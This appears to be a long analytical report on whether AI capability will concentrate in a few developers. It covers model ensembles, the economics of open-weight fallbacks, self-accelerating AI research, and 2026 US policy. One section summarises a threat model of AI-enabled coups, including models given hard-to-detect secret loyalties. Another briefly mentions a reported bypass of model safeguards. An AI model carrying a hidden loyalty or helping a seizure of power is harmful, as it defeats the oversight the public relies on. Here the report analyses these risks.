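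Models can vote on an answer without a judge, but the vote picks the correct answer only if more models give it than give any one wrong answer. Quirke and colleagues cite Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which says that a majority of independent voters is more reliable than one voter if each is right more than half the time. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of five independent voters is right 68% of the time if each is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

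The failures must also be independent. Suppose a model has a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 10%, but 20 attempts per task solve only 49% of the tasks, compared with 88% if it had a 10% chance on every task. Using different models helps only if they fail on different tasks, which is less likely if they were trained on similar text or adapted from the same model.

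Division of labor helps most when a program can check each step. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time completes the whole job only 12% of the time. If a check catches every error and the model can try each step up to three times, the model completes 98% of jobs with about 11% more work.

### How much of this works in practice

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimated how much better a perfect router, which always sends a question to the best model for it, would be than a single model. They ran 21 models ten times on each question of 16 tests. At the same cost, a perfect router would make 54% fewer errors than each test's best single model. It could also match that model's accuracy at 85% lower cost.

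The pool included leading models such as GPT-5.1, so the study doesn't show that small models alone could do this. Perfect routing also removed a smaller share of failures on harder tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, it raised the success rate from 94% to 99%, which removed most of the errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out computer tasks, it raised the rate from 41% to 49%, so more than half of the attempts would still fail.

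Fowler and colleagues also calculated that errors would fall by 82% if a perfect, free judge chose among repeated answers from all the models. That figure is less informative, partly because some of the tests are multiple-choice. On a question with four options, 20 random guesses include the right answer 99.7% of the time.

Real judges do far worse. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 200 tasks each in programming, chess and mathematics. In one method, a model wrote three answers and then chose one. In another, two copies of a model debated and a third combined their answers. The table also includes a 2025 study in which five copies of a model either voted or debated (Choi and colleagues, reanalyzed in *PACE*).

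| Test | One attempt | Several independent attempts | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (Leins and colleagues) | 61.5% | 65.7% | 63.7% |
| Chess puzzles (Leins and colleagues) | 31.0% | 33.0% | 31.9% |
| Mathematics (Leins and colleagues) | 87.9% | 90.5% | 89.1% |
| Average of 14 combinations of model and test (Choi and colleagues) | 67.0% | 74.7% | 71.5% |

Independent attempts did better than debate every time, though some of the differences were small. In the tests by Leins and colleagues, both methods used about three to four times as many tokens as a single attempt. According to the formula, three independent attempts with a perfect judge would have succeeded on the programming tasks about 94% of the time, but the actual rate was 65.7%. The models probably failed some problems on every attempt, and they must sometimes have chosen the wrong answer.

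Choosing among three answers raised the success rate by 9.2 percentage points on the second-hardest quarter of the programming tasks but by only 1.6 points on the hardest quarter. On the hardest chess puzzles, every method did slightly worse than a single attempt. Leins and colleagues conclude that extra computation has little value when a model can't produce a workable solution. The effect also varied between models. On programming, choosing among three answers raised GLM 4.7 Flash's success rate by 18 points and lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 4.

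Systems whose models communicate compare even less favorably with single models when budgets are equal. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed nine studies and found that these systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than single models given several attempts or a similar budget. They did no better than the single models in 74% of the comparisons. Six of the nine studies set out to test the claims made for these systems skeptically, so the average may not be typical of the field.

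His own experiment suggests that debate can fail because the models come to agree on a wrong answer. Five copies of a small Llama model debated difficult exam questions and got 56.7% right. A vote over 16 independent answers got 58.1% right. The difference was not significant, but the debate used 40% more tokens. The debaters agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five copies that answered separately.

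Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain the disadvantage in terms of lost information. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single model has read and worked out, and M a message based on C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the full text does, so an ideal reader of the full text does at least as well. Real models overlook things in long or confusing texts, and then a good summary from another model may help.

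Tran and Kiela gave single models and five multi-agent designs the same token budget for reasoning on questions that require linking several facts. With 500 tokens, the single models averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for debate and 37.6% for a chain of agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on one of the two tests, where a chain of agents scored 66% and the single model 60%. However, the single Gemini model tended to stop reasoning well before using up its budget, so the comparison may not have been equal.

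Models that belong to different owners may each have information that the others lack, so they have more reason to communicate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by giving each of five copies of the Llama model only part of the evidence. The copies found the right answer 18.2% of the time when they debated, compared with 1% for a vote over 30 answers that used about the same number of tokens. But guessing would have succeeded 25% of the time, and one copy with all the evidence succeeded 92.5% of the time with about a thirtieth of the tokens. All five copies shared everything they knew in only 6% of cases. A larger reasoning model scored zero on a smaller version of the test, though stronger models might still share information better.

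Most of these experiments combined copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed Llama with a Qwen model, the two models' errors overlapped less, but voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. None of the experiments compared a group of small specialists with a frontier model at equal cost, so that version of the claim remains untested.

### Does the coordinator need frontier capability?

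When a coordinator divides a job among specialist models, the system can succeed no more often than the coordinator finds a workable plan. Suppose a job has ten parts and the specialists get each one right 99% of the time, but the coordinator finds a workable plan for only half of all jobs. The system then succeeds 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰, or 45%, of the time, and perfect specialists would raise that only to 50%. With the original specialists, a coordinator that planned well 90% of the time would raise it to 81%. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that specialists usually see only their own part of the job, which makes it hard for them to notice a bad plan.

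Choosing a model for a question is much easier than planning a long job, just as a receptionist can send a patient to the right doctor without knowing how to treat the illness. Quirke and colleagues cite a router called CARROT, which predicts each model's quality and cost from the question alone. It scored higher than any single model across a range of costs. Cascades depend more on their judge, because a poor judge accepts bad answers from the cheap model or sends questions to the expensive one unnecessarily.

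For routine jobs, a person can write the plan once and reuse it. For jobs that nobody has divided into steps before, a frontier model may be needed to write the plan. Smaller models could then do most of the work, which would save money, but the system would still depend on a frontier developer for its most important part.

### Frontier developers can combine models too

Companies with better models can also use any technique that improves a group of small models. If a follower's model succeeds 10% of the time and a frontier model 30%, 20 attempts each raise their chances of at least one success to 88% and 99.9%, which are close. On a harder task, where they succeed 1% and 5% of the time, 20 attempts raise those chances to only 18% and 64%. Repeated attempts therefore help followers catch up on tasks that frontier models already do fairly well, but not on the hardest ones.

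Frontier developers can also get the benefits of specialization within one model by using a mixture-of-experts design, like those that Chinese developers use. In Drexler's own example, a translation system from 2017, one organization trained thousands of small, specialized networks together, which shows that a single developer can own all the specialized parts of a system.

One advantage of an independent router is that it can use the best models from every company. But frontier developers can raise their prices or refuse access, and without their models, the router has to rely on weaker ones. The router's owner could also become powerful by deciding which models get customers. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that a few companies might come to dominate orchestration too.

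### Where combinations could replace scale

Small models have the best chance of replacing a large one when a program can check the answers and the models sometimes succeed. Examples include writing software with thorough tests and searching for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Long jobs made up of familiar steps are also suitable if each step has its own check. For example, figures extracted from thousands of company filings can be compared with the published totals. For a large and varied stream of everyday questions, a good router could provide much of a frontier model's quality at lower cost.

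Combinations of smaller models are a poor substitute for one large model when only an expert can recognize a good answer, or when each step depends on everything that came before. Developing a new scientific theory or writing a long legal argument may involve both problems. Combinations also fall short on tasks that none of the component models can do, which is where people most need a frontier model.

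## When must an alternative match the frontier?

For some purposes an alternative only has to be good enough, while for others it has to stay close to parity.

### Where a fixed level is enough

In private use and many public services, the standard a model must meet changes slowly. A family can check whether a model on its own computer sorts medical records correctly, and a city can test one on a thousand old letters from residents. If the model passes, a stronger model elsewhere doesn't make it worse at the task. The standard can still rise, for example if people start using AI to write convincing fraudulent applications.

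Protection against a supplier's decisions also takes less than parity. Suppose a frontier model is worth $10 million a year to a hospital, and an open-weight model on the hospital's own servers would be worth $8 million and cost $1 million to run. If the supplier closes the hospital's account, the hospital can fall back on the open model. The fallback also limits the supplier's price. The most the hospital would pay is

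P = V − (Vₐ − Pₐ) = 10 − (8 − 1) = $3 million,

where V is the value of the frontier model, Vₐ that of the alternative and Pₐ the alternative's cost. Without a fallback, the supplier could charge up to $10 million. The open model has this effect even if the hospital never switches, as long as it could.

If the frontier model improves until it is worth $15 million and the open model stays the same, the limit rises to $8 million. An open model that stays at a fixed level therefore keeps the hospital from being left with nothing, but it protects the hospital less against high prices as the gap between the models grows.

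*Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen (Decentralization Research Center, October 2026), makes the broadest case that alternatives "do not depend on matching the frontier." Vance-Law and Bligen interviewed 36 people who build or study such alternatives, mapped nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards, and included case studies in which OpenMined, the Ethereum Foundation and Civic AI describe their own work. They conclude that working systems exist in every area except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training.

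A map of working systems is good evidence that such systems can exist, but weaker evidence of how many people could rely on them or how well they work, especially since many of the sources describe their own projects. The two exceptions also affect the rest, because a system at another layer still needs chips and often a model that a large developer trained. But Vance-Law and Bligen are interested in AI that helps people live freer and more capable lives, and a fixed standard is the right one for much of that.

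### Competing for customers

A company that wants to take customers from the frontier developers has to offer a better combination of price and quality. If a model charges p for a job and succeeds with probability s, and a failure costs the customer h to repair, the expected cost of the job is

p + (1 − s) × h.

Suppose a frontier model costs $1.20 per job and succeeds 90% of the time, while an open model costs $0.10 and succeeds 80% of the time. If repairing a failure costs $5, the average cost of a job, including repairs, is $1.70 with the frontier model and $1.10 with the open one. If a repair costs $50, the averages are $6.20 and $10.10. The two average costs are equal when a repair costs $11.

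If the models later succeed 99% and 98% of the time at the same prices, the break-even repair cost rises to $110. So an alternative that stays behind the frontier can still win more and more of the routine work. Frontier developers keep the jobs where mistakes are expensive, and customers will pay a lot for those.

### Cyber defense and war

In a contest, how capable a model needs to be depends on the opponent's model. Suppose defenders need three months to find the flaws that a new model can discover, repair them and distribute the fixes. If the defenders have a frontier model and the attackers have an open one that is four months behind, the fixes arrive a month before the attackers can find the flaws. If the attackers have the frontier model and the defenders have the open one, the fixes arrive seven months after the attackers can find the flaws.

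A hospital may not need its own frontier model, because a defender who has one can repair a widely used program and share the fixes with everybody. The hospital then depends on that defender, and on installing the fixes in time.

Military power depends on relative capability too, but a weaker country may not need parity. A fixed level of strength can deter a stronger opponent if it can do enough damage to make an attack unattractive. Deterrence fails if the opponent uses AI to find a way to disable the weaker country's weapons.

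Numbers can also make up for some difference in quality. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat the work that AI systems can do as proportional to

K × e^(γ × I),

where K is the compute available to run them, I is their score on Epoch AI's capability index and γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, according to somewhat dated estimates. A side whose model scores 10 points lower would need between e^1.5 and e^3 times as much compute, or 4.5 to 20 times, to do the same work. Ten points is roughly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released eight months apart. The formula can't hold for tasks that the weaker model never completes, since extra copies don't help with those.

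### Resisting a seizure of power

The most serious argument for matching the frontier is that someone could use the best system to take control of a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do their jobs, a small group could seize power without them. Forethought's summary of the argument, *AI-enabled coups*, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

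Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors for a coup. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, someone could give a model a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to the capabilities a coup requires. Giving other people a comparable model helps mainly against exclusive access. It wouldn't stop a president from replacing army officers with AI systems that obey only the president.

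Exclusive access can also arise within a company if a few executives keep the best model for themselves. An alternative that matched every public model would then still be behind the best one. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026.

With enough compute, the rest of the world might be able to resist a developer whose AI is more capable. OpenAI, the largest user of compute among the frontier developers, had perhaps 11–15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, so everyone else together had six to eight times as much. By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, that could offset a 10-point lead if γ is near 0.15 but not if it is near 0.3. This assumes that the others notice the danger in time, act together and can use all their chips for defense. Their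 compute advantage would be much smaller against a government that took over several developers at once.

Giving more people powerful models is also risky, because some of them may be plotting to seize power. Models that match the frontier protect a society only if the people who would resist have them and can use them to do so. Institutions can also resist without any model of their own. An essay quoted in Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* argues that community-run systems will never match the leading laboratories, but that a dense network of institutions on the deployment side can make those laboratories accountable to many parties. That works as long as the laboratories need customers, permits and staff. Davidson and colleagues worry about the point at which a group with powerful AI no longer needs other people's cooperation.

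Vance-Law and Bligen write that most of the alternatives lie outside the safety debate about a few frontier systems. That seems right for everyday purposes, and their findings don't contradict the coup argument. But a city's independent AI service is of little use if whoever controls the strongest system can shut it down by force. The two positions are compatible only if someone limits the leader's advantage, or if that advantage is too small or brief to use.

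### Can a small lead become permanent?

A simple model shows when a lead stays small and when it runs away. It is an illustration with made-up numbers. Let x be the gap in capability between a leader and a follower, measured in doublings, so that the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^x. The gap changes at the rate

dx/dt = a + r × x − d × x.

Here a is the leader's advantage in resources, measured in doublings per year. The number r is the extra yearly growth that each doubling of lead brings, for example because a better model is better at AI research. The number d is the rate at which knowledge spreads to the follower, and is unrelated to the "d" in dx/dt.

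If d is larger than r, the gap stops changing when

x = a / (d − r).

With a = 0.8, d = 1.5 and r = 0.5, the gap settles at 0.8 doublings, which means the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.7. Closed models have about the same lead over open ones in Mozilla's data. If d is no larger than r, the gap grows without limit. In the table, the gap starts at 0.8 doublings and only r changes.

| r | Leader's advantage after 1 year | After 3 years | In the long run |
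|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 1.7× | 1.7× |
| 1.1 | 2.3× | 3.1× | 4× |
| 1.4 | 2.8× | 6.3× | 256× |
| 1.6 | 3.3× | 15× | no limit |
| 2.5 | 12× | over a billion | no limit |

The last row is unrealistic, since no real process would keep r constant for that long. Only one of the rows for 1.4 and 1.6 has a limit, but after a year the leader is ahead by similar factors, 2.8 and 3.3. People measure capability too imprecisely to tell from the first year which of the two cases they are in.

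The leader's peak advantage may also matter more than its long-run advantage. Suppose r jumps from 0.5 to 2.5 for six months and then falls back. The leader's advantage rises from 1.7 to 3.6 times, and then about half of the extra gap, measured in doublings, disappears every eight months. A company that only sells its model gains one good year, but a group that can use those months to disable its rivals, buy up the chips or take over a government can make its lead permanent, even though d is larger than r most of the time.

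### How strongly a lead feeds on itself

AI's contribution to AI research is the feedback that could raise r. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress gets faster as AI gets better, even without more staff or compute from outside.

Their calculation starts with a 1% gain in the efficiency of training methods, which raises models' scores on Epoch AI's index by about 0.065 points. Judging by engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, each point makes AI research about 9% more productive, so 0.065 points add about 0.59%. Historically, efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, so this eventually raises efficiency by another 0.59%, then 0.34%, and so on. The gains shrink each time and add up to about 2.4%. If each point made research 15% more productive, each gain would be as large as the one before,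 and acceleration would sustain itself.

In the gap model, r rises above zero at that threshold. Below it, a leader advances more slowly than a follower with the same staff and compute, because the leader has already made the easier discoveries. On this estimate, research feedback alone would not let a leader keep widening its lead. But Cunningham and colleagues stress that their figures are very uncertain and that the 9% has been rising. A lead also brings in revenue to buy chips and hire researchers, so r could be positive even if research feedback stays below the threshold.

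The acceleration could also be temporary if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training takes two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. Total efficiency only about doubles, because the other step still needs as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

The best evidence from inside a frontier developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the main findings, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was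 not the reason. Employees mostly described AI as an assistant that sped up their research, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

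These figures allow a rough guess at r. Mozilla's estimate of one doubling every 5.5 months for closed models equals about 2.2 doublings a year. At 1.9 times that pace, Anthropic's models gained about 4.1 doublings in a year. If AI's help contributed none of the extra pace at the start of the year and 80% of it at the end, it raised growth by about 1.6 doublings a year, or 0.4 for each doubling gained. This estimate mixes two measures of capability and leaves out both revenue, which would raise r, and the growing difficulty of new discoveries, which would lower it. If r is 0.4, the gap would keep widening only if knowledge spread very slowly.

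Other evidence suggests that AI is still limited at research. In July 2026 METR wrote that AI agents generally do better than people on small research budgets and worse on large ones. It tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and each further 1% improvement took them about $2,500 of work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models each had up to $10,000 to improve on a recent record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster.

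Participants in that contest had already made many of the easy improvements, and the models were older than the ones METR later learned about at Anthropic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses more recent data from work inside OpenAI and finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete reliably grew much more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts predicted. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, so the disagreement with METR may partly reflect a difference between the companies.

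### Does compute limit the feedback?

AI researchers still need chips to run experiments. If labor and compute are strong complements, a laboratory with many more AI researchers and the same number of chips would have more ideas than it could test. In an earlier study, Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure how easily labor and compute can replace each other, but the results were inconclusive.

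Anthropic's figures allow a crude check. In informal polls, employees who used its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The check assumes that labor accounts for a third of research costs, in line with an older estimate, and that labor productivity rises 12-fold while compute stays the same.

| How labor and compute combine | Research speeds up by |
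|---|---|
| Every experiment needs a fixed amount of both | 1.0× |
| Partial substitutes, with output proportional to labor^(1/3) × compute^(2/3) | 12^(1/3) ≈ 2.3× |
| Perfect substitutes | 12/3 + 2/3 ≈ 4.7× |

METR's 1.9 is closest to the middle row, in which compute slows the feedback but doesn't stop it. The match may be a coincidence, since people are poor judges of their own productivity and not all employees used that model.

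METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it is not confident in that conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. In a July 2026 METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham similarly found that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

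A compute limit would make a runaway lead less likely, but it wouldn't help followers much. It would lower *r* and make *a* depend more on who owns or can rent the chips. A university with an excellent AI researcher and 100 chips could still run only 100 chips' worth of experiments.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and the model that began producing OpenAI's major mathematical results had a loss of about 0.76. That improvement would take almost seven years at the old rate and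 about one year at the new rate.

This looks like the effect of a rising r, but there are more ordinary explanations. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. *gw's Shortform* (2026), an online commentary, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once.

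The supply of chips makes a backlog plausible. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up at least 200,000 of them. In the gap model, releasing a backlog temporarily raises *a*.

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. According to his figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored only 137. Capability was therefore rising quickly while loss barely moved, and the sevenfold change greatly overstates how much overall progress sped up.

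The measurements may be imperfect. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact, but doubts it. Even an accurate curve for one company can't show whether its lead is growing, because its competitors may be speeding up too.

The acceleration that Epoch AI found on three of four capability measures is similarly ambiguous. It began around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which suggests that a new method can speed up the whole industry without AI accelerating its own research. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring many rapid advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. If those advances stay inside the company that makes them, they would raise r much more than anything on record so far.

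### How fast knowledge spreads

Nobody has measured d, but followers have usually learned quickly. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, which worked similarly. Open-weight models have generally stayed within several months of the frontier, which also suggests that knowledge has spread fast enough to limit leads, although their developers had large budgets too.

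According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Those models used less than a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4 and at most 15 times as much as the Swiss public model Apertus. The largest Claude models may be exceptions, and the figure leaves out compute used for experiments. Still, the disclosure suggests that Anthropic's position depends less on enormous training runs than on knowing how to train well. Followers who had that knowledge could apply much of it cheaply.

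Developers therefore have good reason to keep it secret. METR's public assessment omits most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, because Anthropic removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details are commercially sensitive and disclosing them would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes pre-training measurements like OpenAI's as closely guarded trade secrets. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing them would show competitors more clearly where it stands, but competitors can't learn from a loss curve how to reproduce it.

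McCandlish's safety argument has some merit, since a faster race could leave less time to make new models safe. But the same secrecy lowers d. With a = 0.8 and r = 0.5, a fall in d from 1.5 to 0.9 would raise the leader's long-run advantage from 1.7 to 4 times. Raising r from 0.5 to 1.1 while d stayed at 1.5 would have the same effect. Secrecy could therefore give a leader a much larger advantage even if AI never became any better at AI research.

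## Which public and company decisions raise or lower concentration?

Besides keeping methods secret, many other government and company decisions affect how far ahead the leading developers stay. For example, governments decide who may release a model or buy advanced chips, and companies decide whether to publish weights and which suppliers to sign with. In 2026 the US government justified its measures mostly on cybersecurity and national security grounds. Any effect on the number of developers was a side effect, and it is unclear whether some of the measures raised or lowered concentration.

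### Testing models before release

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that set up government testing of powerful models before their public release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" with the help of classified tests of cyber skills. Developers can then give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other selected partners, whom the developers and the government choose together.

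The order describes the process as voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing. According to the legal forum Just Security, the order could not lawfully have required licenses by itself, because it did not invoke any statute that would allow them.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In response, Anthropic cut off all users. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order arbitrary and says it apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic restored access to Fable on July 1, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

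Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to a government request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad release around July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. Its author, Adam Conner, made the same case on the legal site Lawfare in October.

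The legal basis for the June action is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But Fable's users only send questions and receive answers, and never see the weights. The government could reply that users can distill the model, but the same rules don't cover compiled software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the action in court on June 23.

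Release testing could favor large developers because much of its cost is fixed. Suppose that testing, security and paperwork cost each developer $20 million a year. That would be about 0.2% of Anthropic's yearly spending on compute for research and internal use, but 9% of what Z.ai spent on research compute in the year to June 2025. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing can come to protect incumbents and shut out newcomers.

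The usual way to exempt smaller developers is to test only the most powerful models. In the American process, though, the threshold is classified and depends on a model's cyber skills. A small developer's model could exceed it by being good at finding software flaws, and the developer would have to ask the government to find out.

The framework that implements the order is also secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan 2026) reports that the White House finished it by August 1 and previewed it to selected companies, but largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked for it to be published. The administration later refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information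 on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covers (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Government review of new models may protect the leading developers from competitors, but so far this is only a prediction. The immediate effect was to slow two of the leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, because the government held back their models. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that this could help Chinese rivals. But a review mainly delays access for people outside the company. The company's own researchers can presumably keep using the model during the review, and selected partners get it before everyone else.

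In June, OpenAI called for binding rules, including mandatory testing of the most powerful models by a government agency, independent audits and whistleblower protection. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes this to real safety concerns and business interests, since mandatory reviews would favor well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. But OpenAI disliked the process it went through itself and said government control of access should not become the long-term default.

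Conner accepts that a government may sometimes have to stop a dangerous model, but he objects to a president being able to do so in secret. An administration could, for instance, give the newest model to one party's national committee before an election and withhold it from the other's. He therefore wants Congress to require public disclosure of any restriction, let courts review it, and possibly give itself the power to override it.

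Congress has several proposals before it:

- A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- A Senate draft combines a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for developers, and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
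- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require government permission to develop certain advanced models. It was still in committee when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) appeared.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but a Republican president can veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes interest in AI legislation from both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

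### Chip export controls

The United States uses export controls to keep Chinese companies from buying the most powerful AI chips, citing national security. Because advanced chips are scarce, the ones Chinese companies can't buy go to other customers, most of them American.

The export controls probably explain only a small part of the American lead in compute. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that the United States acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute from 2022 to mid-2026, and China about 10%. If China had acquired 20% and every other country's share had shrunk in proportion, the American share would still have been 64% (72 × 80/90). The controls also don't explain why five companies own most of the American chips.

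Stricter chip export controls could, however, slow the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open-weight models. So far these companies have stayed within months of the frontier despite the existing controls, but nobody knows how close they would have come with more chips.

US export rules have changed often. The Biden administration wrote one that capped chip exports country by country and would have covered some model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a later push in Congress to put stricter controls into the year-end defense bill, partly because of allegations that Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, had helped supply restricted chips to China. Crowell & Moring think Congress may act before its new members take office.

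### Limits on open weights

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer repair it, block a dangerous user or switch it off, and users can train away the safeguards. This is the main argument for restricting open-weight models, and it means that a restriction has to take effect before publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. American export rules exempt software that has already spread widely, so they are of little use against weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

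A permanent ban on releasing open-weight models would remove the cheapest protection against closed developers' prices and decisions. If only the United States imposed the ban, it would stop American releases such as Amazon's Ergo, but stronger Chinese models would still be available from foreign websites.

Delaying the release of open models is a milder option. Suppose developers could publish an open model only 12 months after the frontier reached the same capability. If capability doubles every 5.5 months, the frontier would be ahead of open models by a factor of 2^(12/5.5), or about 4.5, instead of today's 1.7. Defenders would have a year to fix the flaws that such a model can find. If they needed only three months, most of the delay would reduce competition while doing little for cybersecurity. A longer delay would make more sense for biological weapons, because defenses against them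 take years to build.

Congress has also considered encouraging open release. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. The leading laboratories want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes granting the exemption if the laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests.

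The institute concedes that few models are suitable, because they have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models and safe enough to publish, without revealing too much about trade secrets. Still, under the bargain, anyone who builds on open models would no longer depend on a few researchers at a large company for the next release.

### Agreements among the leaders

Antitrust exemptions also matter because an agreement among competitors to slow down looks like a cartel, since they are agreeing to sell a worse product than they could. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers.

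An agreement among leading developers to pause could help followers catch up, but its effect depends more on what it restricts than on how long it lasts. Suppose the leaders stop improving their models for six months, and the followers are four months behind. At their old pace, the followers would catch up after four months, though they would probably take longer because they could no longer learn from new frontier models. If the leaders paused only releases and continued their research, they would still have their full lead when the pause ended.

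The exemption's effect also depends on what kinds of cooperation it permits. A single law might let the leaders cooperate on safety, which could let them take more time over testing, and against distillation, which could help them keep followers out.

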